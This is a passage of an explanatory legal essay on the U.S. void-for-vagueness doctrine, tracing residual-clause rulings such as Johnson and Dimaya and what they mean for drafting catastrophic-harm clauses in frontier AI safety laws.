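# Vagueness Rulings on Residual Clauses and Their Lessons for AI Law

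## What makes a law void for vagueness?

Under the United States constitutional rule called void for vagueness, a law is invalid if it gives people no fair notice of what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Defendants raise the rule mostly in criminal cases, though judges also apply it, with more tolerance, to laws that carry only civil penalties (fines the government seeks without a criminal conviction). Between 2015 and 2019, the Supreme Court used the rule to strike down three clauses of federal law that depended on a "serious potential risk" or a "substantial risk" of harm. Legislators who want to prevent disasters from advanced AI now face a similar wording problem.

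### The two grounds

The Constitution does not mention vague laws. Courts derive the rule against them from the Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Fourteenth Amendment has its own due process clause for the states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), a briefing for legislators, the same standard applies to state and local laws.

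The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic statement of the fair-notice ground in *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). An Oklahoma law required contractors on state projects to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality where the work is performed". Each day of violation was a separate offence, punishable by a fine of $50 to $500 or three to six months in prison. General Construction was building bridges near Cleveland, Oklahoma, and paid some of its labourers $3.20 a day. The state's labour commissioner told the company that the current rate was $3.60, although his own survey of local employers had found daily wages from $3.00 to $4.05. Justice Sutherland, writing for the Court, concluded that no single "current rate" existed and that a "locality" might be an area measured in rods or in miles. He wrote that a law violates due process when people of common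 intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application".

A law can be void for vagueness because it fails to give fair notice to people who want to obey it, or because it allows officials to enforce it arbitrarily. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), Justice Marshall explained that a vague law leaves basic policy choices to police officers, judges and juries, who then make them case by case, according to their own views. He added that when a vague law touches on protected expression, people avoid saying things they have every right to say because they are unsure where the law draws the line.

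Eleven years later, in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court described arbitrary enforcement as the more important of the two concerns. Police in California had stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years under a statute against loitering or wandering the streets and refusing to identify oneself to an officer. A state court had read the statute to require "credible and reliable" identification. At oral argument, the state's lawyers said that a jogger without identification might satisfy one officer with his name and address, while another might question him about the route he had run. The Court struck the statute down because it contained no standard for deciding when a suspect had complied. Justice O'Connor traced the concern to an 1876 case, in which the Court had warned legislatures not to "set a net large enough to catch all possible offenders"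 and leave judges to decide who was rightfully detained.

### An unjust price for sugar

*United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921) shows how the doctrine works. In October 1919 Congress amended the Food Control Act, a wartime statute, so that anyone who willfully made "any unjust or unreasonable rate or charge" in dealing in necessaries risked a fine of up to $5,000, two years in prison, or both. Prosecutors charged the St. Louis grocery company over two sales of sugar, about 50 pounds for $10.07 and a 100-pound bag for $19.50, or roughly 20 cents a pound. The trial judge threw out the indictment, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed. Chief Justice White wrote that the section "forbids no specific or definite act" and that enforcing it would be the same as punishing anything harmful to the public interest that a court and jury found unjust.

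White supported this with evidence in a footnote. Federal judges had been trying in good faith to explain to juries what an unreasonable price was, and they had come up with incompatible tests. Judge McCall in Tennessee told a grand jury that if a dealer bought one lot of shoes at $8 a pair and an identical lot at $12 after prices rose, then sold both at $18, he was clearly profiteering on the cheaper lot. Judge Rudkin in Washington told a trial jury that a seller could charge by the market value on the day of sale, and that the original cost mattered only as evidence of that value. The same sale could therefore be a crime in Memphis but legal in Spokane. Judge Connor in North Carolina thought that a dealer could break the law even while selling at a loss. Administrators had also made what White called "persistent efforts" to devise a workable standard, and he counted those efforts against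 the statute too.

### Why a duty to be reasonable can still be valid

A speed limit of 75 miles an hour leaves almost nothing to argue about because the driver has a speedometer and the officer has a radar gun, but a duty to drive at a reasonable speed gives them no number to check against.

Montana tried the second kind of rule. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997), drivers had to keep to a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the road and the view ahead. In 1998 the Montana Supreme Court held this part of the law void on its face under the due process clause of the state constitution, and it repeated the holding in a companion case, *State v. Stanko*. Stanko had been driving at 85 mph. The court noted that his car was fairly new and in excellent condition, the day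 was clear, the rural road was dry and traffic was insignificant, and it could not say that the rule clearly forbade his speed. The vote was 4–3, as reported in Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998), and the attorney general promised to ask the legislature for a limit of 75 mph on interstate highways.

A single state court decision, reached by one vote, is weak authority for the idea that reasonableness is too vague a standard for drivers. Oklahoma's lawyers in *Connally* had told the justices that courts had upheld bans on driving faster than was "reasonable or prudent" in numerous cases. There are decent reasons for upholding them. Seventy-five miles an hour is far too fast on black ice, and no legislature can set a limit for every mix of fog, worn tyres and traffic. The driver can see the relevant conditions, and a court judges how he drove on one road on one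 day. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in 1913, and repeated in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), that the law is full of cases where a person's fate depends on correctly estimating some matter of degree.

Justice Sutherland wrote in *Connally* that the U.S. Supreme Court's earlier decisions had generally upheld inexact laws when their words had a technical meaning well known to the people they covered or a settled meaning in the common law (law that judges build up case by case), or when the text or its subject supplied "a standard of some sort". He admitted that the line between the laws the Court upheld and those it struck down was sometimes hard to state. *Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that the Court has heard vagueness claims for over a century and still has no intelligible test. Justice Thomas has questioned whether the doctrine has any basis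 in the Constitution.

In *Grayned*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an inexact law. Richard Grayned had joined about 200 people in a protest beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, and was fined $25 under an ordinance against willfully making any noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session. The Court called the question close. "Noise" and "diversion" were loose words, but a conviction required an actual or imminent disruption of normal school activity, proof that the defendant's noise was the cause, and willfulness. Anyone there could see whether lessons were going on. The year before, the Court had struck down a Cincinnati ban on gathering on sidewalks and annoying passers-by, because annoyance depends on who is passing.

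Willfulness is a form of *scienter*, the knowledge or intent that a law requires before it punishes. Scienter helps a law survive a vagueness challenge because it spares people who break the rule by accident. How much it helps depends on what the defendant must know. The Congressional Research Service, citing a lower court, notes that a defendant can hardly claim he lacked notice if the government must prove he knew, or should have known, that his conduct was unlawful. Scienter helps much less if the government need only prove that he meant to do what he did. The Food Control Act's ban on unjust prices was struck down even though the Act contained the word "willfully". A grocer always sets prices on purpose, but that doesn't mean he knows which prices are unjust.

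### Challenging a law, and when

A *facial challenge* is a claim that a provision is invalid as written, while an *as-applied challenge* is a claim that it is invalid on the facts of one party's case. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a federal ban on machine guns, with an exception for possession "by or under the authority of" a police department. The lead rifle instructor of a state police force won an as-applied challenge because no reasonable officer in his position could have known whether his job and his supervisor's approval counted as authority. The ban remained law, but if he had won a facial challenge, it would have been invalid for other people too.

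Courts usually prefer to decide vagueness claims as applied, except where free speech is at stake. In some cases the Supreme Court has said that, outside that area, a facial challenge can succeed only if a law is vague in all its applications, and that someone whose conduct the law plainly covers cannot complain on behalf of others. *L. Cohen Grocery* is hard to reconcile with the all-applications rule, since a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would be unjust by anyone's test, and the majority in *Johnson* relied on that example to reject the rule. The Congressional Research Service still describes the case law as not entirely clear. The same disagreement arose in *State v. Stanko*, Montana's speed case, where Regnier dissented and wanted to consider whether the rule was reasonably clear as applied to the driver's own conduct. Justices Holmes and Brandeis were similarly narrow in *Connally*,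 agreeing that General Construction should win, but only because it had not broken the wage law by any measure available around Cleveland.

General Construction won before anyone had prosecuted it. The commissioner had threatened the company and its officers with criminal charges, and the possible fines and prison terms were large because each day counted as a new offence. The company asked a federal court to stop state and county officials from enforcing the law, got a temporary injunction, and kept it on appeal. Clothing dealers brought the same kind of suit against prosecutions under the Food Control Act, and the U.S. Supreme Court followed *L. Cohen Grocery* in *Tedrow v. S. T. Lewis & Son Dry Goods Co* (1921). The grocer in *L. Cohen Grocery* had taken a greater risk by waiting to be indicted and then challenging the statute as a defence.

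To sue early, a challenger has to show a real prospect of enforcement. In *Kolender*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited Lawson's 15 earlier stops as evidence of a "credible threat" that police would detain him again. A company that objects to a new statute may fail at this step if nothing suggests that anyone means to enforce it against the company's conduct. An early suit also gives the court few facts to judge, and the company often ends up arguing that the provision is invalid on its face, which is the harder claim to win.

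### Residual clauses

Suppose a city bans hazardous cargo from a tunnel and defines it as "gasoline, fireworks, propane, or any other material that presents a serious risk of fire". The words after "propane" are a *residual clause*, the closing part of a statutory definition, which covers anything not listed that meets a general description. A driver carrying propane knows the ban applies. A driver carrying lithium batteries, hay or whisky has to estimate the risk of fire and decide whether it is serious, perhaps by comparing it with the risk from fireworks. The officer at the tunnel entrance has to make the same judgment and may reach a different answer. This uncertainty alone does not make the clause void, since both of them can at least inspect the truck. Lawyers took the name from the closing words of the definition of "violent felony" in the Armed Career Criminal Act, the clause at issue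 in *Johnson*.

*Catch-all* is the broader term and covers any open-ended item in a legal list. The Food Control Act's ban on unjust prices was one. The Act also listed much narrower offences, such as hoarding, which it defined, and destroying food to push up its price.

AI safety laws present drafters with the same choice. These laws put duties on frontier developers, companies that train AI models above a size threshold set by statute, and the duties depend on a definition of the severe harm to be prevented, here called the catastrophic-harm clause. Legislators can list the harms they already fear, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, but they cannot list the harms of systems that nobody has built yet. A developer could ignore any new danger missing from a closed list, so drafters are tempted to add a catch-all at the end. The Congressional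 Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has accepted how hard it is to anticipate every set of facts, and in *Kolender* the justices counted it against California that more precise wording was not "impossible or impractical". A state defending an AI catch-all would argue that more precise wording is both impossible and impractical for unknown harms. A developer would reply that it has to decide today which unnamed harms to guard against, with no better information than the legislature had.

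## Why did the Supreme Court strike down the clause in Johnson?

The residual clause of the Armed Career Criminal Act required federal judges to estimate how dangerous an imagined crime would be. They couldn't inspect that crime the way the driver and the officer in the tunnel example could open the truck and look at the cargo. In June 2015, the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that nobody could make these estimates predictably enough to justify the prison sentences that followed.

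### The statute and the shotgun

Federal law bars felons from possessing guns. When *Johnson* reached the Court, a felon who broke this rule normally faced at most 10 years in prison. The Armed Career Criminal Act raised the penalty to between 15 years and life if he had three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a "serious drug offense". How a judge classified one old conviction could therefore add five years or more to a sentence.

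A crime punishable by more than a year in prison could count as a violent felony in two ways. It counted if the prosecution had to prove the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force against another person. It also counted if it "is burglary, arson, or extortion, involves use of explosives ...". The part from "otherwise" onwards is the residual clause.

According to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *Johnson* (2015), the Act was a political compromise. Its sponsors wanted long federal sentences for people who kept committing robberies and burglaries, but President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have made those state crimes federal. In 1984 Congress attached the penalty to a federal gun offence, so robberies and burglaries counted only as past convictions. Two years later it widened the definition of qualifying crimes and added the residual clause. Federal judges then had to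 sort thousands of crimes, most of them defined by the states, into violent and non-violent.

Samuel Johnson came to the FBI's attention in 2010 for his part in a white-supremacist group. He told undercover agents that he made explosives and planned to attack the Mexican consulate in Minnesota and "progressive bookstores", and he showed them an AK-47 rifle and about 1,100 rounds of ammunition. He later pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon. Whether the 15-year minimum applied depended on his criminal record, not on his talk of attacks. The government relied on three convictions: attempted robbery in 1999, and robbery and possession of a short-barrelled shotgun in 2007. The trial judge counted all three and sentenced him to 15 years.

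Without the conviction for possessing a shotgun, the government was one short of the number it needed. Possessing a shotgun involves no force against anyone, and it is not burglary, arson, extortion or a crime using explosives, so it could count only under the residual clause.

### Imagining a burglary

Two people in a parking lot had told police that Johnson and another man offered to sell them drugs. Police then found the shotgun and five bags of marijuana in a car where Johnson was a passenger. Those facts were irrelevant to the sentence because, under the *categorical approach*, a court judges a past conviction by how the law defines the crime and ignores what the defendant did.

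The Supreme Court had adopted this approach to the Act in *Taylor v. United States* (1990). The statute refers to a person with three previous "convictions", which suggested to the Court that Congress cared about the crime named in the judgment. The Court also had a practical reason, since a sentencing judge may have no good way to find out what happened many years earlier, especially if the defendant pleaded guilty and the court kept no record of the facts.

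The approach works reasonably well for a listed crime such as burglary, because the judge can compare one legal definition with another. The residual clause gave the judge no definition to compare. Risk depends on how people commit a crime and how their victims react, and a criminal code doesn't describe either. In *James v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court held that judges should ask whether the conduct covered by a crime's legal definition is seriously risky for other people "in the ordinary case", meaning the typical version of the crime. Judges have to work out for themselves what that version is.

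Alphonso James had a Florida conviction for attempted burglary of a dwelling. The Court began with ordinary legal research into how Florida defined the offence. The state's attempt statute covered "any act toward the commission" of an offence, which might include buying a crowbar, but its highest court had required an overt act directed at entering or remaining in the building. The justices then had to picture a typical attempt, guess what would happen next, and estimate the chance that someone would get hurt.

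Justice Alito, writing for the majority in James, described an armed burglar who meets a police officer, a security guard or a member of a neighbourhood watch, or a homeowner who gives chase. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought that in a typical encounter the occupant would shout "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar would run away. Although the categorical approach excludes the facts of the case, Alito took the homeowner's motive from James's own file, which described someone throwing a hammer through a window.

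Alito argued that prosecutors usually convict someone of attempted burglary because another person interrupted him, so the attempts that lead to convictions involve confrontations more often than completed burglaries do. Scalia answered that burglary is dangerous because the burglar gets inside. A man convicted only of an attempt never got in, and he almost certainly hurt nobody, or he would have been convicted of assault or murder. Alito wrote that no one had brought any hard statistics to the Court's attention, and Scalia conceded that his own approach left judges to estimate risk without them. Alito's side won five to four, and James kept his 15-year sentence.

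### Two uncertainties at once

Eight years later, Scalia wrote the majority opinion in *Johnson* and used the two imagined burglaries as evidence. He wrote that the residual clause offered "no reliable way to choose" between them.

The first of two defects the majority found was that judges did not know how to estimate the risk of an imagined crime. Scalia quoted an appeals judge, Alex Kozinski, who had asked how to identify the ordinary case of a crime: by a statistical analysis, a survey, expert evidence, "Google? Gut instinct?" The ordinary case of witness tampering might involve a bribe or a threat of violence. Even a judge who settled that question still had to imagine the aftermath. Burglary and extortion were on Congress's list, and neither normally injures anyone at the moment of the crime. The danger comes later, when a resident walks in on the burglar or the extortionist turns violent.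 Judges therefore had to look beyond the criminal act, and they had no rule for how far into the future to look.

The clause's other defect was that it left judges unsure how much risk a crime had to pose to qualify. "Serious potential risk" is imprecise, and the word "otherwise" required judges to interpret it in light of the four listed crimes, whose risks vary widely. A burglar may enter an occupied house at night or an empty one in the afternoon. An extortionist may threaten to break someone's legs or to reveal an affair. Alito had acknowledged in *James* that the risk of injury from an anonymous blackmailer who collects his payments by mail "approaches zero". If a crime had to be only as dangerous as that form of extortion, almost any felony would qualify.

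The majority's holding depends on the combination of two uncertainties. A judge applying the clause had to estimate the risk posed by a crime in the abstract, without knowing how much risk was enough to qualify. Scalia allowed that each uncertainty "may be tolerable in isolation", but together they produced "more unpredictability and arbitrariness than the Due Process Clause tolerates". The Court therefore did not hold that either one alone would make a law void, and a lawyer who cites *Johnson* against another statute has to address that limit.

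### Four attempts at a test

In *L. Cohen Grocery*, the Court had treated failed efforts to find a workable standard as evidence of vagueness. In *Johnson*, it applied the same reasoning to its own four failed attempts since 2007 to explain the residual clause.

In *James* the majority compared attempted burglary with its closest counterpart on the list, completed burglary, and found the risks comparable. That method works for attempted burglary, but most crimes have no counterpart on the list. Scalia asked in his dissent whether drunk driving was more like burglary, arson, extortion or a bombing. He proposed that judges find the least risky of the four listed crimes, which he thought was burglary, and count any crime at least as risky as that one. Alito replied that this would hardly help a judge who had to compare burglary with an unrelated crime, such as escape from prison, without statistics.

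The next year, in *Begay v. United States* (2008), the Court considered whether drunk driving fell under the clause. Larry Begay, who had threatened his aunt and sister with a rifle, had 12 convictions for drunk driving, and New Mexico treated the fourth and any later offence as a felony. Justice Breyer assumed that drunk driving presented a serious potential risk of injury. He held that it still fell outside the clause, because a crime had to resemble the listed ones "in kind as well as in degree of risk posed", and those typically involved "purposeful", violent and aggressive conduct. Congress, in his view, was worried about people who might deliberately point a gun and pull the trigger. If risk alone were enough, the Act would also reach reckless polluters and seamen whose inattention causes accidents.

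Scalia agreed that Begay should win but thought that the Court had invented the new requirement to dispose of one case. The government had pointed to about 17,000 deaths a year in alcohol-related crashes, and Alito, dissenting, compared similar totals with the number of murders committed during burglaries, which had peaked at 123 in the years he examined. Scalia objected that annual totals do not show how dangerous a single drunken drive is. More pedestrians may die crossing the street each year, but crossing the street is not a serious risk. A proper comparison would divide the injuries by the number of drunken journeys, leave out injuries to the drivers themselves, and do the same for burglary, but nobody had those numbers.

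In *Chambers v. United States* (2009), the Court did have statistics. It had to decide whether an Illinois offender's failure to report to a penal institution was a violent felony. An appeals court had suggested that data would help, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report on Federal Escape Offenses in Fiscal Years 2006 and 2007* (2008) analyzed federal cases. The justices relied mainly on that report to conclude that people who fail to report are not significantly more likely than others to attack or resist whoever comes to arrest them. This was probably the best-supported answer of the four, but no comparable report existed for tens of thousands of other crimes. Scalia added in *Johnson* that a study can have flawed methods or concentrate on rare forms of a crime.

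*Sykes v. United States* (2011) dealt with an Indiana law against fleeing from police in a vehicle. The majority relied on common sense and used statistics only to confirm it. But the offence ranged from starting a high-speed chase to failing to stop immediately after an officer's signal, and a judge cannot use common sense to determine where in that range the ordinary case lies. The Court also limited the *Begay* test to crimes of strict liability (which require no guilty state of mind), negligence and recklessness.

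Lower courts also struggled to apply the clause. Before *James*, one appeals court had held that driving a dump truck without the owner's consent was a violent felony, and another had held that walking away from a prison honour camp was one too. After *James*, some judges assessed a conspiracy by the danger of the agreement alone, while others included the chance that the conspirators would carry it out. Courts also disagreed about battery of a police officer, which could involve only the slightest touch. One assumed that the encounter might "explode into violence", while another thought this assumption insulted trained officers.

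Alito considered all this unremarkable. The justices also disagree repeatedly about the Confrontation Clause, a defendant's constitutional right to face the witnesses against him, and nobody concludes that it has no meaning. The Court mostly hears cases on which lower courts have split, so its docket makes the disagreement look worse than it is. The majority accepted that even clear laws produce close cases, but it gave the most weight to judges' disagreement about "the nature of the inquiry", meaning which facts and which stretch of time they should consider. This answers Alito better than a count of conflicting rulings would have, because the Supreme Court can settle a borderline crime if judges agree on the question. A ruling on attempted burglary did not help a judge in a conspiracy case who did not know whether to look at the agreement or at what the conspirators might do next.

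Johnson's shotgun raised the same difficulty. A judge might consider only the risk that the gun would go off by accident while someone possessed it, or also the risk that its owner would later use it in a crime. The list included burglary and extortion, which suggested that remote injuries could count, but nothing showed how remote they could be.

### Clear cases do not save a vague clause

The government and Alito argued that the Court had to uphold the clause because some crimes plainly fell within it. Alito's examples included attempted rape, attempted kidnapping and possessing a loaded weapon intending to use it unlawfully on someone. He relied on the all-applications rule for facial challenges from *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982).

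The majority admitted that some of the Court's opinions could be read to suggest that a vague provision is constitutional "merely because there is some conduct that clearly falls ...", but held that the Court's decisions contradicted this idea. Its first example was the ban on unjust prices in *L. Cohen Grocery*, which the Court had struck down even though some prices would plainly have violated it. Alito answered that this law had been vague in all its applications. Scalia replied that this made the rule a tautology, because once the Court finds a law vague, it can declare the law vague in every application, whatever the facts.

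He also suspected that many of the supposedly easy cases were hard. The government had cited Connecticut's crime of rioting in a prison, which sounds violent, but Connecticut defined it to include taking part in any disturbance, strike or "organized disobedience" to the rules. So the ordinary case might be a riot, a food fight in the cafeteria, or some prisoners refusing to move.

The Court held in Johnson that a few clear cases cannot save an otherwise hopelessly vague provision, but it did not hold that a few unclear cases make a provision unconstitutionally vague.

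### Shades of red and real-world risk

The government had filed a 99-page appendix of federal and state laws with phrases similar to those in the residual clause, such as "substantial risk" or "unreasonable risk". Alito warned that if the clause was too vague, all of these laws were in danger, and he called the decision "not a blast from a sawed-off shotgun" but a nuclear explosion.

Scalia's first reason why the other laws were safe was that almost none of them tied the phrase to a confusing list of examples. He repeated a comparison from a footnote to his dissent in *James*. The phrase "shades of red" causes no confusion by itself, but it does when a drafter lists "fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue" and then adds colours that "otherwise involve shades of red". Navy blue is not a shade of red, so the reader doubts what the drafter meant by the general phrase. The Act similarly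 listed burglary and extortion, which can be committed in an empty house or by letter, alongside explosives.

Examples usually make a general phrase clearer, and nothing in *Johnson* suggests otherwise. The Court objected because the clause's examples had little in common in their level of risk, which was what mattered. A list of arson, bombing and poisoning a reservoir would have helped judges far more in understanding what "serious" meant.

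Scalia's other reason, which he called more important, was that almost all the laws in the appendix required a court to assess the risk of what a particular defendant did on a particular occasion. He wrote that "as a general matter" the Court did not doubt laws that apply "a qualitative standard such as 'substantial risk' to real-world conduct", and he cited a 1914 case that had contrasted actual conditions with imaginary ones. If a law makes it a crime to create a substantial risk of death while hunting, jurors may disagree about what is substantial, but witnesses can tell them where the hunter stood, which way he fired and who was in the trees. The residual clause required courts to apply a similar standard to an imagined version of the crime rather than to what the defendant did.

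None of the laws in the appendix was before the Court, and "as a general matter" and "almost all" leave room for exceptions. Even so, six justices chose to reassure legislatures about this kind of wording. The Harvard Law Review's comment predicted that the decision's effect would be broader than the majority admitted and narrower than Alito feared, mainly because it would press Congress to write criminal statutes more precisely and encourage defendants to challenge badly written ones.

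### Alito's way of saving the clause

Alito thought the Court could have avoided the vagueness problem by dropping the "ordinary case" test for the residual clause and looking at what each defendant had done. The words "ordinary case" do not appear in the Act, and the justices had imposed the test themselves. If a reasonable reading of a statute will keep it constitutional, a court should adopt that reading. Alito considered this one reasonable because Congress had used the word "element" in one half of the definition and "conduct" in the other, which suggested that "conduct" meant real events.

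He argued that his reading might also be fairer to defendants. Suppose one crime leads to injury in 10 per cent of cases and another in 90 per cent. Under the categorical approach, an offender who commits the first crime in a dangerous way may escape the longer sentence, while one who commits the second without endangering anyone receives it. He added that missing records would count against the prosecution, which had to prove that the conviction qualified, and that a jury could find the facts if the Constitution required it.

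The majority declined to abandon the categorical approach. It said that the government had not asked it to, and that the reasons given in *Taylor* applied to the residual clause as much as to burglary, since the Act referred to convictions and reconstructing old crimes was utterly impractical. Alito found it hard to take the government's not asking seriously as a reason. Johnson had not asked the Supreme Court to hold the clause vague either. He had made that argument in the lower courts and dropped it. The justices heard the case in November 2014 on whether shotgun possession fell under the clause, then ordered a second argument on vagueness, which they heard in April 2015.

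Alito has the stronger argument on the procedural point. The practical objection is harder to dismiss, because his reading would have turned many sentencing hearings into small trials about events that happened decades earlier. He replied that the categorical approach had also proved hard to apply, and that the majority's own case against the clause rested on that difficulty.

He also objected that vagueness doctrine exists largely to avoid trapping innocent people, while a sentencing rule applies only to someone already guilty of a crime. The majority answered that the rule against vagueness covers laws that fix sentences as well as laws that define crimes. It also found that the clause invited arbitrary enforcement by judges, a concern that does not depend on the defendant's innocence.

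Alito also objected that the Court had rejected the same vagueness argument in both *James* and *Sykes*, and that in *Sykes* only Scalia had thought the clause unworkable. Nothing had changed since then, he wrote, except that the Court had grown weary. The majority replied that both rulings had dealt with vagueness briefly, without full argument from the parties, and had considered only the phrase "serious potential risk", not the extra uncertainty of applying it to an imagined crime. Scalia also argued that this kind of mistake shows up only with time, as later courts fail to achieve the predictability that the earlier court had promised. The Court overruled *James* and *Sykes*, but left the four listed crimes and the rest of the definition in force.

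### Two votes for the result alone

Six justices joined the vagueness holding: Scalia, Chief Justice Roberts, and Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan. Thomas and Kennedy agreed only that Johnson should win, and Alito dissented.

Thomas would have decided the case by interpreting the statute. He found the risk from merely possessing a short-barrelled shotgun too remote to count, because possession hurts nobody unless the owner chooses to do something more. He cited reported convictions in which police had found the weapon locked in a cabinet in an empty home or in the trunk of a car, and one in which it had no firing pin. Kennedy agreed with Thomas about the shotgun, and with Alito that the clause was not vague, whether judges applied it to the ordinary case of a crime or to what the defendant actually did.

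Thomas also doubted the doctrine itself. He wrote that until the late 19th century, courts read vague penal laws (including laws enforced by civil fines) narrowly instead of striking them down. When an English statute imposed the death penalty for stealing "sheep, or other cattle", judges considered the last words too loose for a capital crime and applied the law only to sheep. Parliament then passed another act that named specific animals, including bulls, cows and lambs. The Supreme Court first used due process to nullify a vague law in 1914. Thomas believed that it had since used the doctrine much as it used substantive due process (the theory that the Due Process Clauses protect certain rights that the Constitution does not list), first against economic regulation and later against limits on abortion. He left open whether the original meaning of "due process of law" could support the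 doctrine. Scalia did not respond to this history.

Thomas and Alito both insisted that judges could apply the residual clause in a principled way, but they disagreed when they applied it to Johnson's crime. Thomas concluded that the ordinary case of possessing a shotgun like Johnson's was not a violent felony, and Alito concluded that it was. Alito reasoned that law-abiding people rarely own these weapons, that they are easy to hide under a coat, and that anyone who risks prison to have one is likely to use it violently.

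## What did Dimaya and Davis add?

In *Johnson*, Scalia had assured legislatures that courts could safely apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. Congress had used the same phrase in another definition of violent crime, but judges had long applied that definition to an imagined typical version of the crime instead of what the defendant did. The Supreme Court struck down that definition in *Dimaya*, a 2018 immigration case, and a nearly identical one in *Davis*, a 2019 gun case, each by five votes to four.

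### A clause without a list

The U.S. Supreme Court's immigration case, *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), concerned James Dimaya, a man from the Philippines who had lived lawfully in the United States since 1992. He had two California convictions for first-degree burglary, neither of which involved violence, according to SCOTUSblog. Under immigration law, a non-citizen convicted of an "aggravated felony" faces almost certain deportation, and that term includes a "crime of violence" as section 16 of the federal criminal code defines it. An immigration judge and an appeals board decided that burglary was such a crime. While Dimaya was appealing, the Court decided *Johnson*, and the federal appeals court in California relied on it to hold the definition vague.

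The first half of section 16 covers crimes in which the prosecution must prove the use, attempted use or threat of force. The second half, section 16(b), is a residual clause that covers any other felony that "by its nature" carries a certain risk. It resembles the clause in *Johnson*, with some differences.

| | Armed Career Criminal Act | Section 16(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of risk | "serious potential risk" | "substantial risk" |
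| Risk of what | "physical injury to another" | "physical force against the person or property of another" |
| When it must arise | no stated limit | "in the course of committing the offense" |
| Listed examples | burglary, arson, extortion, crimes using explosives | none |
| What judges assessed | the ordinary case of the crime | the ordinary case of the crime |

Justice Kagan wrote for the majority. Ginsburg, Breyer and Sotomayor joined her opinion, and Gorsuch, who had taken Scalia's seat, joined most of it. Kagan found that section 16(b) had both of the defects identified in *Johnson*, an imagined crime and an uncertain threshold of risk. The government had already conceded that judges had to work with the ordinary case. While defending the clause at issue in *Johnson*, its lawyers had warned the justices that section 16(b) would be "equally susceptible" to the objection. The government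 also did not claim that "substantial risk" was any more definite than "serious potential risk", a distinction that Kagan called "slicing the baloney mighty thin".

Dimaya's own crime, burglary, showed how little guidance the clause gave. California defines burglary so broadly that it covers both armed intruders and dishonest door-to-door salesmen, and the appeals court had noted that only about 7 per cent of burglaries involve violence. In a separate opinion, Gorsuch asked whether an ordinary kidnapper is someone who throws a victim into a car trunk or a parent without custody who picks up a child from daycare. He also asked whether judges should account for thieves switching from guns to computers, and whether they should consider burglary in one neighbourhood or nationwide.

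### The time limit, the force requirement and the missing list

Chief Justice Roberts, who had joined the majority in *Johnson*, dissented with Kennedy, Thomas and Alito. He and the government argued that the differences in wording made section 16(b) clear enough, even for a criminal law. (Deportation is a civil matter, and the justices also disagreed about whether that allowed Congress to be less precise.)

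The government relied most on the time limit. Because the risk had to arise "in the course of committing the offense", a judge could ignore anything that might happen afterwards. Kagan replied that this excluded very little. A burglary lasts as long as the burglar stays in the building, so a judge could still consider everything likely to happen there. The limit would exclude an injury from a booby trap after the burglar had left, but such traps are too rare to affect the ordinary case. At two oral arguments the justices pressed the government to name a crime that the time limit made easier to classify, and it offered only Johnson's crime, possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. Its lawyers argued that firing a gun is not part of possessing it. Kagan answered that a criminal who fires a gun possesses it at the time.

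Roberts thought the time limit mattered because *Johnson* had treated remote consequences as part of the problem. Scalia's opinion in that case said that picturing the criminal's behaviour was "not enough" and that judges also had to imagine how the crime "subsequently plays out". Roberts argued that the criminal's behaviour was enough under section 16(b). He cited an appeals court that had counted soliciting an assault as a violent felony under the older clause, reasoning that the person solicited might later carry it out. The shotgun's owner might keep it in a closet, in a car or in pieces, and none of these creates a substantial risk that he will attack someone.

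Roberts describes *Johnson* more accurately than Kagan does on this point. Kagan wrote that none of the Court's decisions under the Armed Career Criminal Act had turned on events after the crime. That is true of the results, but it leaves out Scalia's concern about how far ahead judges had to look. Still, the time limit doesn't solve the problem Kagan cared about most, because a judge who can ignore what happens after a burglar leaves a house may still be unable to say what an ordinary burglar does inside it.

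The government made a similar argument about force. It said a judge estimating the risk of injury had to picture the crime and then trace the events leading to someone getting hurt, whereas the risk of force depended only on the criminal's conduct. Kagan replied that picturing the conduct was almost always the hard part. The Court had also defined "physical force" in an earlier case as force capable of causing pain or injury, so a judge had to consider consequences anyway.

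Roberts conceded that force was not much easier to measure than injury. He relied instead on section 16(b)'s limit to the risk that the offender himself would use force against a person or property, which left out accidents and the reactions of other people. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), the Court had unanimously held that drunk driving that caused serious injury fell outside section 16(b), because a drunk driver who hits someone does not "use" force against that person in any ordinary sense. Under the clause that *Johnson* struck down, drunk driving had split the justices in *Begay* and led them to invent a test that they soon limited. Kagan answered with the rule from *Johnson* that an easy case does not save a vague law.

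The dispute over the list of examples matters most for anyone drafting a similar clause. In *Johnson*, Scalia had compared the four listed crimes to a list of "shades of red" that included navy blue. The government argued that Section 16(b) avoided this confusion because it had no list. Kagan agreed that the four crimes had not helped judges and had driven many of them "a little batty", but she did not think they had caused the vagueness. If they had, she reasoned, the Court could have told judges in *Johnson* to ignore them and kept the rest of the clause. She wrote that without the listed crimes "those dual flaws yet remain".

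Roberts thought this reading of *Johnson* was too convenient. The word "otherwise" had forced judges to measure risk against four crimes that had little in common, and much of Scalia's opinion covered the Court's failed attempts to make that comparison. Scalia had called the list the crucial problem in two earlier dissents. Roberts added that nobody in *Johnson* had asked the Court to ignore the list, and that ignoring it might have widened a criminal law, which is a job for Congress. Section 16(b) had no list, so a judge applying it only had to know what "substantial" meant, and Roberts cited a dozen decisions in which the Court had interpreted that word.

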